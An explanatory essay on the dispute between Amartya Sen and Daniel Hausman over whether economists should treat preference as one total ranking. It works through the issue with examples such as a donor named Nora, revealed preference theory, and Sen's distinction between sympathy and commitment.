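# Is preference a single total ranking? The dispute between Amartya Sen and Daniel Hausman

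## What is the dispute about?

Economists explain people's choices by their preferences, and often judge policies by how far they satisfy those preferences. Since the 1970s the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has objected that the word "preference" covers several different things, which no longer coincide when a person acts on principle and against her own interest. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, grants most of the objection but wants economists to keep a single concept of preference, a ranking of the alternatives by everything the person finds relevant to the choice.

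Suppose Nora reads that a foreign government tortures prisoners. The news does not make her unhappy, and her own life will go the same way whether or not the torture stops. But she thinks the torture is wrong, and she has 500 dollars to spare. She can donate the money to a group that works to stop the torture (*d*), spend it on a weekend by the sea (*w*), or leave it in her savings account (*s*). She donates it. If she could not have donated, she would have taken the weekend, which would do more for her than saving the money.

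What does Nora prefer? That depends on what one orders her options by.

| Ordered by | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| what she chooses, or would choose | donate | weekend | save |
| how well off she expects to be | weekend | save | donate |
| what she judges morally right | donate | weekend and save, level | |

One friend might say that Nora would have preferred the weekend but felt she had to give, while another might say that she preferred giving, and both would be using "prefer" correctly.

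### Rankings, choices and utility

The dispute depends on a few terms from choice theory. A person's preference relation is written ≽, where *x* ≽ *y* means that she ranks *x* at least as high as *y*. She strictly prefers *x* to *y* (*x* ≻ *y*) when *x* ≽ *y* but not *y* ≽ *x*, and she is indifferent between them (*x* ∼ *y*) when both hold. In this notation, Nora's moral ranking of her three options is *d* ≻ *w*, *d* ≻ *s* and *w* ∼ *s*.

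Economists usually assume that such a relation is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options *x* and *y*, either *x* ≽ *y* or *y* ≽ *x*. Nora's indifference between the weekend and the savings account does not violate completeness, because she has compared them and found no moral difference. If she could not say how stopping torture weighs against a weekend, her ranking would have a gap. The entry *Preferences* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people often manage despite such gaps. Once Nora knows that donating comes first, she need not order the other two options.

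Transitivity means that if *x* ≽ *y* and *y* ≽ *z*, then *x* ≽ *z*. Suppose that Nora's ranking ran in a circle, with *d* ≻ *w*, *w* ≻ *s* and *s* ≻ *d*. Every option would rank below another, so she could not use the ranking to choose among all three. Another argument for transitivity is that people with circular preferences can be exploited, an idea the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits in its basic form to Frank Ramsey. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap to a stamp she likes better. After three swaps she owns the stamp she started with and is thirty cents poorer. The argument works only if she keeps paying regardless of the earlier trades, and she might stop if she remembers them.

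So far nobody has chosen anything. A choice function records choices and leaves rankings out. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, define it as a function *c* that attaches to every non-empty set of options one member of that set. Leaving aside the sets with a single option, Nora's looks like this:

- *c*({*d*, *w*, *s*}) = *d*
- *c*({*d*, *w*}) = *d*
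- *c*({*d*, *s*}) = *d*
- *c*({*w*, *s*}) = *w*

Her choices are "rationalizable", meaning that a single preference relation, *d* ≻ *w* ≻ *s*, ranks the option she takes from each set above the others in it. Rubinstein and Salant also state the test for this, which is that a person who chooses an option from a set must also choose it from any subset that contains it. Nora would fail if she donated with all three options open but took the weekend when saving dropped out, because the first choice needs *d* above *w* and the second needs *w* above *d*. The test rules out 18 of the 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 ways to fill in the four lines above. The remaining six each fit a different strict order of the three options.

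A utility function assigns a number to each option so that *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) exactly when *x* ≻ *y*. With finitely many options, every complete and transitive ranking has such a function. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent Nora's ranking of *d*, *w* and *s*, and so do 900, 2 and −40, because only the order matters. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, warns that talk of "maximizing utility" makes utility sound like a special good that everybody pursues, when it is only an index of a ranking. Nora maximizes this function by donating, even though she would have been better off at the sea.

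### How preference came to mean choice

Economists once used "utility" to mean pleasure. They held that people seek pleasure, and they derived preference from it: a person prefers *x* to *y* if *x* gives her more pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the break with this idea to Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909. Pareto argued that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, so social scientists should make do with orderings. In 1934 John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen argued for excluding measurable utility altogether, though they still took an ordering to be something in a person's mind. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew" and define preferences in terms of choice, without reference to the mind.

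That is the origin of revealed preference theory, the view that a preference is nothing more than a pattern of actual or possible choices. On this view, if Nora takes *d* when she could have had *w*, she has "revealed" a preference for *d* over *w*, and there is no further fact about which she prefers. The view is attractive for a science because people can observe what Nora buys but not how she decides. Samuelson's proposal had great influence, although according to the encyclopedia most economists did not fully accept it, and he may have changed his own mind later.

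In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) shows how these definitions make anybody an egoist. An observer who sees you take *x* and reject *y* declares that you prefer *x*, then defines your personal utility as a numerical representation of that preference. Unless your choices are inconsistent, you then maximize your own utility whatever you do. Nora has given up a weekend for strangers, yet in what Sen calls "this enchanted world of definitions" she has furthered her own interests. He adds that Joseph Butler preached against this trick in the 1720s.

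### The exchange from 1973 to 2024

Sen attacked the revealed preference approach in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). He gave *Rational Fools* as a lecture at Oxford in October 1976 and published it the following summer. Its central distinction is between sympathy, a concern for others that affects one's own welfare, and commitment, a motive that does not depend on expecting to benefit oneself. Nora acts from commitment. In 1985 Sen made the stronger claim that a committed person's choices need not reflect her own goals at all.

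Hausman's direct reply came out of a workshop at the University of St. Gallen in May 2004. Sen gave the keynote address, and in 2005 the journal *Economics and Philosophy* printed it with papers by Philip Pettit, Hausman and Hans Bernhard Schmid. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, break Sen's critique into three steps:

1. Commitments are important in human behavior.
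2. Rational choice theory, at least as most economists interpret it, cannot accommodate them.
3. We therefore need a theory of rational action that can.

Hausman accepts step 1 and rejects step 2. He thinks commitments are among the factors that shape a person's preferences, so a theory that starts from the finished ranking already accounts for them. Pettit also rejects step 2, but for a different reason, and Schmid accepts all three steps. The debate led to a book, Peter and Schmid's *Rationality and Commitment* (2007), in which thirteen philosophers and economists discuss Sen's claims and Sen replies at the end.

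Hausman set out his position in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). He later had to answer critics other than Sen. Erik Angner argued in 2018 that economists do not use Hausman's concept of preference and need no explicit definition of it. Francesco Guala argued in 2019 that a purely mental account leaves out committees, animals and robots, to which one can also ascribe preferences. Johanna Thoma defended a version of revealed preference theory in 2021. Hausman answered all three in his 2023 paper, which appeared in the journal's 2024 volume. He conceded Guala's point and now limits his account to human preferences.

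### Common ground

Both Sen and Hausman reject revealed preference theory, but for different reasons. Sen says it presumes too little, because there are sources of information about preference and welfare other than choice, such as asking the person. He says it also presumes too much, because a choice may be a compromise among many considerations, and personal welfare may be only one of them. He also finds the theory "remarkably mute", since it explains behavior by preferences and then defines preferences by behavior.

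He does grant that it has content, because observed choices could turn out to be inconsistent. But it is hard to tell when they are. If Nora donates in March and goes to the sea in April, she may be inconsistent, her tastes may have changed, or she may just like variety. Sen (1993) later criticized the notion of consistency itself in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, arguing that nobody can determine whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

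Hausman puts more weight on belief. Suppose Nora had gone to the sea because she wrongly thought the group had shut down. An observer who knew it was still taking donations would mistakenly infer that she prefers the weekend. Without knowing what she believes, he cannot infer her preference from her choice or predict her choice from her preference.

Thoma responds to this kind of case by redescribing the choice. Nora chose from {*w*, *s*}, the options she believed she had, so we learn nothing about *d* from her taking *w*. Hausman replies that the observer can then no longer tell from behavior what Nora was choosing between. He needs to know her beliefs, which he can infer only by assuming something about what she wants. Even taking her word for it means assuming that she aims to tell the truth. This seems decisive against anyone who hoped, as Samuelson did, to avoid all claims about the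 mind. It is less damaging to Thoma, who can say, as Hausman admits, that economists may use facts about people's beliefs without a theory of where those beliefs come from.

Some preferences could not be revealed by any choice. Rubinstein and Salant give a small game in which two players each pick *a* or *b*. Both players like it best if both pick *a*, next best if both pick *b*, and least if they fail to match. The first player can show by her own moves that she would rather match than not, but she cannot choose between "both *a*" and "both *b*" because she does not control the other player. Yet an economist who says "both *b*" is worse for everybody relies on that ranking. Hausman makes the same point about games in general and about elections, where people vote according to who they want to win but no single voter chooses the winner.

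Sen and Hausman also agree that preferring something is different from expecting to gain by it. In Hausman's example, Abigail prefers that the Republicans win back the Senate, though she is rightly convinced that the result will make no difference to her interests.

Both also think that motives are complicated. In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, Hausman (2005) places himself "very much in Sen's camp" on the complexity, incompleteness and context dependence of preference, and he accepts that supposing one notion can capture every influence on choice has intellectual drawbacks. In the 2023 paper he calls a complete and transitive ranking of the complex alternatives people face "a remarkable intellectual achievement", one that actual people do not manage. He treats the axioms as idealizations that may fit someone's choice among a short list of cars reasonably well but fit the whole of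 a person's life badly. So he need not hold that Nora has a complete ranking in her head.

### Two open questions

Sen and Hausman still disagree about whether economists should work with one concept of preference or several. Sen would keep the rows of Nora's table separate and specify each time which one "preference" refers to. Hausman would reserve the word for her ranking by everything she finds relevant, on which she prefers to donate, and would call the other rows her expected advantage and her moral judgment. Both proposals preserve all the facts about Nora. Hausman describes the single concept as a modelling choice that is sensible for many purposes in explaining and predicting choices, but very poor for understanding how people deliberate. Experiments can't refute a modelling choice, but one can ask how well it serves its purpose.

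The other question is whether a rational person can choose against her preference. The answer depends partly on what "preference" means. If it means expected advantage, Nora chose against hers when she donated, and few people would call her irrational for it, but if it means her ranking by everything she finds relevant, she did not. Hausman takes economists to assume that someone who knows which options are open never picks one when she prefers another.

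However, relabelling does not answer the claim Sen makes in his later St. Gallen keynote, *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005). He argues there that a person can follow rules of behavior that go beyond pursuing her own goals, even when those goals already include concerns other than self-interest. Nora's donation does not test this, because stopping the torture is plausibly one of her goals. A test would need a case in which she wants to bring something about, even after all her concern for others is counted, but holds back because other people have goals too.

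## Why does Sen say that "preference" has several meanings?

There are two natural ways to define what a person prefers. One can say that she prefers whatever she chooses, or that she prefers whatever she expects to leave her better off. In *Rational Fools*, Sen writes that he has no strong view about which use is correct. He objects to using both at once, a point he had already made in his 1973 paper. The double use allows an argument like this:

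1. If a person chooses *x* when she could have had *y*, she prefers *x* to *y*.
2. If she prefers *x* to *y*, she expects to be better off with *x*.
3. So if she chooses *x* when she could have had *y*, she expects to be better off with *x*.

Line 1 is true by definition if "prefers" means "chooses", and line 2 is true by definition if "prefers" means "expects to gain more from". But line 3 follows only if the word means the same in both lines, and then at least one of them needs evidence. Nora donated even though she expected to gain more from a weekend by the sea. If "prefers" means "chooses", she prefers donating, and line 2 is false of her. If it means "expects to gain more from", she prefers the weekend, and line 1 is false of her.

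An economist who follows Samuelson in defining preference by choice, but still treats it as a guide to what is good for people, is using both definitions. Shopping makes this hard to notice. When Nora buys apples, economists relate her preferences to her own basket of goods because, according to Sen, that basket, or her household's, is the only one she controls. Economists therefore can't tell from her grocery bills whether she cares about anybody else.

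Sen traces the assumption of self-interest back to Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that every agent acts only from self-interest. Edgeworth did not believe this of people in general, but he thought it was accurate enough for war and trade. The alternative he considered was utilitarianism, in which people would act for the happiness of everybody. Sen replies that there are many motives between these two. People act for their families, friends, neighbours and social class, so the scarcity of utilitarians in business does not show that everyone there is an egoist.

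### Sympathy and commitment

In Sen's own example, someone who is made sick by knowing about torture feels sympathy, while someone like Nora, who feels no worse off for knowing about it but is ready to help stop it, has a commitment. Suppose that Nora's neighbour Omar reads the same article and can't sleep. He also gives 500 dollars, because he expects the relief to be worth more to him than a weekend away. Sen calls behaviour based on sympathy egoistic "in an important sense", because someone like Omar is pained by other people's pain and helps himself by helping them.

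Economists can easily accommodate Omar. They can treat his distress as an externality, an effect of other people's situation on his welfare, and still assume that he picks what is best for him. Some standard results about markets would fail, but the basic structure of the models would survive. Nora's donation violates the assumption that people pick what is best for them, because she chose an option that was worse for her than another she could have had. When Sen says here that commitment involves counterpreferential choice, he means a choice like Nora's, which goes against her ranking of the options by expected advantage.

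Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B takes the large apple. A complains that this was unfair. B asks which one A would have taken, and A says the small one. B replies that A has no reason to complain, since he got the small one. If A would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, B is right, because A would have been just as happy to see B with the large one. A's anger suggests that taking the small apple would have been a sacrifice for him.

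### Would she have done it anyway?

Sen gives two definitions of commitment. On the narrow one, a person acts from commitment if she chooses something that she believes will leave her with less welfare than another available option. Someone who harms her own interests by miscalculating has therefore not acted from commitment. When outcomes are uncertain, Sen uses expected welfare instead, which in the simplest case means weighting the welfare from each outcome by its probability. Suppose the weekend is worth 500 dollars to Omar. His gift would pay for one prisoner's lawyer, and the peace of mind Omar would get from that prisoner's release is worth 1,000 dollars to him. If he puts the chance of release at 60 percent, giving is worth 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 dollars to him, and he can give out of self-interest. If he puts it at 30 percent, giving is worth only 300 dollars to him, and he acts from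 commitment if he still gives.

The narrow definition misses people who would accept a sacrifice but happen not to face one. Suppose Nora's employer pays donors a bonus so large that donating leaves her best off, but she would have donated without it. Sen offers a wider definition to cover such cases. Her choice still counts as commitment if there is at least one counterfactual condition in which donating would not be best for her and she would donate anyway.

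Suppose Nora would feel so guilty at the sea that donating is better for her after all. An economist might say that she is donating just to avoid guilt. On the wider definition, she still acts from commitment if she would have donated even without the prospect of guilt. If the guilt would be mild enough that she would still enjoy the weekend more, her donation counts as commitment on the narrow definition too.

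Sen admits that the counterfactual is hard to establish, because people do not always know what they themselves would have done. His wording also counts some choices as commitment when they are not. Suppose Nora gives only for the bonus, but would have given at her own expense if she had once met one of the prisoners. Her gift qualifies because there is a condition in which she would sacrifice her own advantage, although commitment had nothing to do with it. A better test would be whether she would still give if the bonus were removed and nothing else about her changed.

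Sen concedes that commitment plays little part in most shopping, apart from things like boycotting South African avocados. He expects it to matter more for public goods such as roads and street lighting, which many people can use at once. If a town charges residents for street lighting according to how much they say they benefit, each of them gains by understating the benefit. Economists have designed schemes that give people an incentive to be honest, on the assumption that they will otherwise say whatever profits them. Sen doubts that people are like this, and he illustrates how they would behave if they were. A stranger asks a local the way to the railway station. The local points to the post office instead and asks him to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open the envelope and take anything valuable.

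Sen makes a similar argument about work. No employer can supervise everything, so every economy relies on people who work properly even when doing so is not in their interest. He does not measure how much of this comes from commitment, and some of it may come from habit or fear of disapproval. He says that the amount of commitment will differ from one area to another, and that observing people's choices is not enough to measure it.

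### One ordering with four jobs

According to Sen, economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, sum up her idea of what should be done and describe what she actually does. Suppose instead that the news of the torture does bother Nora somewhat, and that she has come to think saving the money is morally better than spending it at the sea, because she could still give her savings away next year. Her options are still to donate (*d*), take the weekend (*w*) or save (*s*).

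| Ordering | What it reports | Nora's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | her welfare, including the effect of sympathy | *w* ≻ *d* ≻ *s* |
| *B* | her own interests, leaving sympathy out | *w* ≻ *s* ≻ *d* |
| *C* | what she chooses, or would choose | *d* ≻ *w* ≻ *s* |
| *M* | what she judges morally best | *d* ≻ *s* ≻ *w* |

These are four different orderings of the same three options, so an economist who calls any one of them Nora's preferences misreports the other three. One ordering would be enough only if all her motives happened to rank the options alike, as Martins notes in a discussion of Sen's later work.

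The title *Rational Fools* refers to people who have a single ordering for every purpose. Such a person can be rational in the limited sense that her choices are perfectly consistent. But Sen says that she must be "a bit of a fool" if she has no use for the difference between what she would enjoy, what is good for her and what she ought to do. His insult is aimed at the imaginary person in economic models. Sen thinks these models make people too simple, whereas other critics often complain that they make people more complicated than they are.

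Sen doubts that two orderings are enough. In 1955 John Harsanyi had distinguished a person's "ethical" preferences, which she has when she considers society impartially, from her "subjective" preferences, which express what she actually prefers, on the basis of her personal interests or anything else. Sen finds it unclear whether the subjective preferences are about her choices or her welfare. He also asks where to put someone who makes sacrifices for her neighbourhood or social class, since she is neither being impartial nor pursuing her own welfare.

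None of this makes commitment irrational. Nora's choices follow ordering *C*, which is complete and transitive. Economists also use "rational" in a stronger sense, on which a person must be able to justify each act by her self-interest. Sen finds three assumptions in this, and thinks that a reasonable person can drop any of them:

- She judges acts only by their consequences. Someone who keeps a promise because she gave her word does not.
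- She judges each act separately, and ignores the value of having a rule. Someone who pays her bus fare because fare-paying is a good rule does not, if this one fare makes no difference.
- She counts only the consequences for herself. Nora counts those for the prisoners.

Sen borrows a reply from Henry Sidgwick for the last of these. If an egoist may ask why she should give up her own happiness for someone else's, we may ask her why she should give up a pleasure today for a larger one next year.

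### Rankings of rankings

Sen's own proposal is to rank the rankings, an idea he first presented at a conference in Bristol in 1972. Let *X* be the set of options and *Y* the set of possible orderings of *X*. A meta-ranking is an ordering of *Y*. With three options *Y* has six members, or thirteen if we allow ties. Nora might rank three of her orderings morally like this:

1. *C*, because it puts donating first
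2. *A*, because it gives the prisoners' suffering at least some weight
3. *B*, because it gives that suffering none

Her moral ordering *M* would go above all three. Ranking the others is still useful because people often fall short of what they judge best, and Nora may want to say which ways of falling short are worse. If she can't live up to *M*, it is still better for her to act on *C* than on *A*. Sen does not require her to rank all the members of *Y*, and he expects most people's meta-rankings to have gaps.

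A meta-ranking need not be about morality. People also have preferences about their own tastes, such as wishing they liked vegetarian food more or enjoyed smoking less. An addict can say that he is better off with heroin given his current tastes, but that he would rather not have those tastes. A single ordering would let him express only the first claim.

An observer needs more information to construct a meta-ranking than choices can supply. Choices reveal at most *C*, and for the other orderings he has to ask. Sen gives a neat example of what he could learn by asking. Suppose that Nora's welfare ordering is *A*, and the observer wants to know whether the step from the weekend down to donating is larger for her than the step from donating down to saving. He shows her two altered orderings, like a policeman showing a witness pictures of suspects, and asks which looks more like hers:

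- *d* ≻ *w* ≻ *s*, which swaps the weekend and donating
- *w* ≻ *s* ≻ *d*, which swaps donating and saving

Swapping two options that are far apart should distort her ordering more than swapping two that are close. So if she picks *w* ≻ *s* ≻ *d*, donating and saving are closer together for her than the weekend and donating. By asking enough such questions, the observer can work out how large the differences are as well as their order. Sen uses this method to show how much economists give up when they look only at choices. He does not claim that it is the best way to measure welfare.

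He also says that the structure is not yet a theory. Knowing that Nora ranks *C* above *A* is not enough to predict which of the two she will act on tomorrow. An economist would also need an account of how her moral judgments affect what she does.

### What a committed person aims at

On the 1977 definitions, commitment is what separates a person's choice from her expected advantage. They leave open what she is doing instead. She may be pursuing some other goal, or she may not be pursuing a goal of her own at all. In *Goals, Commitment, and Identity* (1985), Sen separated these possibilities by splitting the usual picture of a self-interested person into three assumptions:

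- Self-centred welfare: her welfare depends only on her own consumption and other features of her own life. How other people fare, or whether a procedure was fair, does not affect it.
- Self-welfare goal: her only goal is to maximize her own welfare.
- Self-goal choice: she bases her choices entirely on the pursuit of her own goals.

Sympathy violates the assumption of self-centred welfare. Omar loses sleep over strangers, so his welfare depends on theirs. He may still satisfy the other two assumptions if all he wants is to feel better and he donates for that reason.

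Commitment can violate the self-welfare goal. In the original case, Nora wanted the torture to stop even though it did not affect her welfare, so she had a goal besides her own welfare. She gave up a weekend to pursue that goal, so her choice still satisfies self-goal choice.

According to Sen, commitment can also violate self-goal choice. Suppose Nora and Omar share a garden with one sunny corner, where she wants a plum tree and he wants a bench. He would not stop her from planting the tree, and she would not feel bad about depriving him of the bench. Her only goal in this matter is her own welfare, which the tree would improve. She leaves the corner alone anyway, because Omar has plans for it too. Sen would say that her goal has not changed but that she chooses not to pursue it. His critics doubt that this is coherent, since one could say that she has acquired a new goal, such as treating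 Omar fairly.

"Counterpreferential choice" therefore covers two kinds of choice. When Nora donates, she chooses against her expected advantage. In the garden, if Sen is right, she chooses against her own goals as well. Someone can accept that people often choose against their expected advantage but deny that anyone ever chooses against their own goals.

### Is an altruist committed?

Suppose that Omar wants the torture to stop for the prisoners' sake, and that he also sleeps better once he has helped. Sen does not make clear whether Omar acts from sympathy or from commitment. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, attributes part of this ambiguity to Sen's use of "sympathy" for both a feeling and a motive. If Omar hears that the government has released the prisoners, he feels better without having done anything, so no motive is involved. If he donates, he may be aiming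 to help the prisoners, with his own relief as a side effect, or he may be helping them in order to sleep. In both cases his welfare depends on theirs, which is all that Sen's definition of sympathy requires.

Peacock argues that when Sen calls sympathetic action egoistic, he does not require the person to aim at maximizing her own welfare. But then it is hard to separate sympathy from commitment by comparing levels of welfare. On the narrow definition, Omar's gift is commitment if the relief is worth less to him than the weekend, but not if it is worth more. He could want the same thing for the same reason in both cases, and it seems odd for his motive to depend on how well he sleeps afterwards. On the wider definition, if Omar would have donated even after a sleeping pill had cured his insomnia, he acted from commitment, although donating was best for him.

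Peacock concludes that commitment differs from sympathy in the reason a person acts on, whatever welfare she expects. He finds two kinds of altruism in Sen, one that works through sympathy and one that belongs with commitment. Distinguishing commitment from sympathy by the person's reason fits the way we ordinarily talk about motives better than the narrow definition does, but it is harder to apply. We have to find out which of his reasons Omar acted on, whereas the narrow definition only required us to compare how well off he expected to be with and without the donation.

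If Omar wants the prisoners to be safe for their own sake, he violates the 1985 assumption of self-welfare goal, regardless of how well he sleeps. He still satisfies self-goal choice, because he is doing what he can to bring about something he wants. So he counts as committed if commitment only requires having goals beyond one's own welfare, but not if it requires acting against one's own goals. Sen uses "commitment" in both senses. An economist can add the prisoners' safety to the list of things Omar wants and then rank his options as before. To describe Nora in the garden the same way, the economist would have to add something that, on Sen's account, she does not want.

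## Why does Hausman want a single total ranking?

When Nora leaves the sunny corner of the garden to Omar, Sen says that she chooses not to pursue her own goals. On Hausman's concept of preference, she prefers to leave it to him, because she knows she could plant her tree there and doesn't. Hausman bases this concept on how economists use preferences. They explain and predict what people do from their constraints, beliefs and preferences. Nora's regard for Omar's plans is neither a belief nor a constraint, so if it affects what she does, it must do so through her preferences.

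### Five axioms

Textbooks usually present completeness and transitivity as the axioms for preferences. Hausman counts five, because economists also rely on the other three when they predict choices from preferences:

1. Completeness: this rules out gaps in a person's ranking.
2. Transitivity: this rules out rankings that run in a circle.
3. Context independence: her preference between *x* and *y* does not change from one context to another or depend on what else is available.
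4. Stability: her preferences stay largely the same over the period an economist is studying.
5. Choice determination: if she knows which options are open to her, she never picks one when she prefers another, and if she prefers one of them to all the others, she picks it.

Hausman uses these axioms to narrow down what "preference" can mean. He writes that preferences "must be the sort of thing of which these axioms could be true". The axioms do not define preference, since someone whose ranking has gaps violates the first axiom and still has preferences.

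Completeness separates preferences from wants. A preference always compares one option with another. Nora can want a weekend by the sea and also want to help the prisoners, but we could not tell from a list of her wants which comes first.

Transitivity can fail even for someone who ignores nothing she cares about. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, describes a buyer who is comparing three cars:

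| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Z | X | Y |
| Price | Y | Z | X |

To save effort, she looks at two cars at a time and picks the one that is better on two of the three counts. She then prefers X to Y for comfort and speed, Y to Z for comfort and price, and Z to X for speed and price. So taking everything relevant into account does not guarantee a transitive ranking.

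Hausman admits that context independence is the least realistic of the five axioms. Someone may prefer bread to cereal at breakfast when there is butter, and cereal to bread when there is none. An economist can keep the axiom by treating bread with butter available and bread without it as different options, but then the number of options grows quickly. In another of his examples, whether Jack prefers one scoop of ice cream or two depends on whether he has had a large dinner, has an upset stomach, is on a diet or might drip on his suit. These four yes-or-no circumstances make 2⁴ = 16 situations, and a choice of one or two scoops in each makes 32 options. Jack would have to compare 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs to have complete preferences about ice cream. Hausman concludes that, strictly speaking, the axioms fit only preferences among complete states of the world, which is an idealization.

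If Nora's preferences are stable, an economist can use what he learned about her in March to predict what she will do in April. Without stability, he could attribute every failed prediction to a change of taste.

Most of Hausman's argument rests on choice determination, which implies that preferences move people to act and include everything that affects a choice apart from beliefs and constraints. Suppose an economist ranked Nora's options by her pleasure and her bank balance, but left out her moral commitments. His ranking would put the weekend at the sea first, but Nora donates even though she knows she could go. Choice determination is false of his ranking, and can be true only of one that includes her commitments.

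This argument depends on the axioms and on the fact that there are people like Nora, which Sen was the first to insist on in this debate. If everyone were an egoist, a ranking by expected advantage could satisfy all five axioms. The axioms don't rule this out, because they don't restrict the content of preferences. Hausman notes that someone who consistently sought pain for herself could satisfy them too.

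### Total, subjective, comparative, evaluation

Hausman's full term for a preference is a "total subjective comparative evaluation". He uses "evaluation" to mean only a ranking that influences choices, wherever it came from, however complicated it is and whether or not it is rational. Lehtinen (2013), in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, adds that evaluations are more like judgments than feelings. "Comparative" just makes explicit that evaluations rank one option against another.

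"Subjective" means the person ranks the options as she understands them. If Nora thinks the hotel by the sea has a heated pool, she is ranking a weekend with a pool, even if the owners filled it in last year.

"Total" means that everything that influences a choice, other than beliefs and constraints, does so by influencing the ranking. Hausman contrasts this with partial rankings, such as Jill's ranking of her options by how much she would enjoy them, or by how much they would help her uncle. Either one would match her total ranking only if nothing else mattered to her.

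He also distinguishes a total ranking from an "overall" one, which is closer to what people usually mean by "prefer". An overall ranking may include many considerations, but it leaves out some that compete with it. Suppose Nora has promised to help Omar move house. She might say, "I'd prefer to go to the sea, but I promised." Her overall ranking puts going to the sea first, though the promise outweighs that preference. Her total ranking includes the promise, so it puts helping Omar first.

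In 2005 Hausman spoke of an "all-things-considered" ranking. His 2023 paper does not explain why he dropped the phrase, but the phrase could suggest that the person has thought carefully about everything. Hausman denies that a total ranking requires this. It "contrasts with a partial ranking, not with an ill-considered ranking", he writes. Jill may have based parts of her ranking on a whim, and she may have overlooked something important.

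A problem with Hausman's account of "total" is that he moves from everything that *influences* a choice to everything the person *finds relevant* to it, and people can be influenced by things they don't find relevant. Suppose a web page lists two groups that help prisoners, and Nora clicks on the first. She would have clicked on the other if it had been listed first, although she doesn't think the order matters. If her total ranking includes everything that influences her, it includes the order of the list, but if it includes only what she finds relevant, it doesn't fully determine her choice.

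Behavioural economists have found many effects of this kind. Decancq, in *Taking Preferences Seriously*, describes two ways to deal with them. Economists can treat the context as changing people's preferences or as a separate cause of choice. Hausman takes the first approach, which keeps choice determination. But then Nora's preferences depend on things that she would dismiss as irrelevant, so describing them as a ranking by everything she finds relevant is a little misleading.

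### Preferring without gaining or choosing

Hausman has to rule out the two definitions that Sen found in economics. In 2005 he argued against one of them, which defines preference as expected advantage, by pointing out that people can have preferences about wars in the twenty-second century. Nora may prefer that there be none, although she will be dead by then. Even if she enjoys the thought of a peaceful future, she prefers that there really be peace, and she could enjoy the thought just as much if it were false.

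Hausman's example against defining preference as choice comes from *Pride and Prejudice*. When Darcy proposes to Elizabeth, he would rather she accepted than refused, but he can't choose her answer.

Darcy wants Elizabeth to accept of her own accord, and it is hard to describe a situation in which he chooses that. A defender of the choice definition might say that he would choose "yes" if the answer were up to him, but then Elizabeth would not be the one deciding.

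### Two pizzerias

Beliefs matter even when a person does choose, as in the case where Nora wrongly thought the group had shut down. An example of Guala's shows how much an observer can still infer. Tony and Vincent both have dinner at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes there because he likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony likes Vesuvio better, but believes that it is closed tonight. If we assume that each man knows Bella Napoli is open, there are four possibilities:

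| He prefers | He believes | He goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Vesuvio | both are open | Vesuvio |
| Vesuvio | Vesuvio is closed | Bella Napoli (Tony) |
| Bella Napoli | both are open | Bella Napoli (Vincent) |
| Bella Napoli | Vesuvio is closed | Bella Napoli |

An observer who sees a man walk into Bella Napoli can rule out only the first row, so she can't infer both his preference and his belief from where he eats. If she also knows that he thinks both places are open, only the third row is left, and she can infer his preference. If she knows instead that he prefers Vesuvio, only the second row is left, and she can infer his belief.

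In retelling the story, Hausman adds that Tony is wrong to think Vesuvio is closed. This makes the case harder for revealed preference theory. If Vesuvio were closed, a defender could say that Tony had only one option, and the observer could confirm this by trying the door. If it is open, only Tony's belief keeps him away. Thoma answers that Tony chose from the options he believed he had. This implies that Tony and Vincent made different choices, although they walked through the same door.

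Decancq, an economist, wonders how much beliefs matter in practice, since most studies that estimate people's preferences from their choices deal with situations where beliefs are fixed. Beliefs do seem fixed when people buy groceries with a price on the shelf, but Nora has to guess whether her money will help the prisoners. Even the grocery study relies on an assumption about beliefs, namely that the shoppers have read the prices.

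### One word for one thing

Sen could accept all this and still ask why economists should not call several rankings preferences, as long as they say which one they mean. Hausman gave four reasons in 2005 and repeated them in his book. The fourth is that game theory can't predict what players will do unless their preferences are total. Lehtinen lists the others:

1. Economists already use the word this way.
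2. It separates what a preference is from what it depends on.
3. It roughly fits how people ordinarily use "prefer".

Lehtinen calls these three pragmatic and gives them much less weight than the fourth. The first is true of economists when they explain and predict choices, but Sen's complaint was that they also use preferences to measure welfare. Hausman defends what economists do with preferences but criticizes what they often say about them.

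The third reason is the weakest. People say "I'd prefer to go to the sea, but I promised", and in his 2023 paper Hausman admits that total rankings conflict with how most non-economists think about choice. He now says that economists may revise the ordinary concept if they make the change clear and the new concept matches their practice. That is reasonable, but he gives up most of the support he wanted from ordinary language.

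I find no such problem with the second reason.

Suppose an economist uses "preference" for both Nora's ranking by enjoyment and her moral ranking. The two conflict, and he still needs a word for the ranking she acts on, because he needs that ranking to predict what she does. If he saves "preference" for it, he can ask how much enjoyment and duty each contribute to it. Hausman thinks the complexity of people's motives belongs in an account of how they form their preferences.

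Such an account also keeps the single ranking from being trivial. An economist who can say only that David chose *x* because he preferred it could give the same explanation for any choice anyone makes. Hausman's book therefore distinguishes "final" preferences, which rank the available actions, from "distal" preferences, which rank the properties and consequences of those actions. As Decancq explains, Hausman reads expected utility theory as an account of how people form final preferences from their distal preferences and beliefs.

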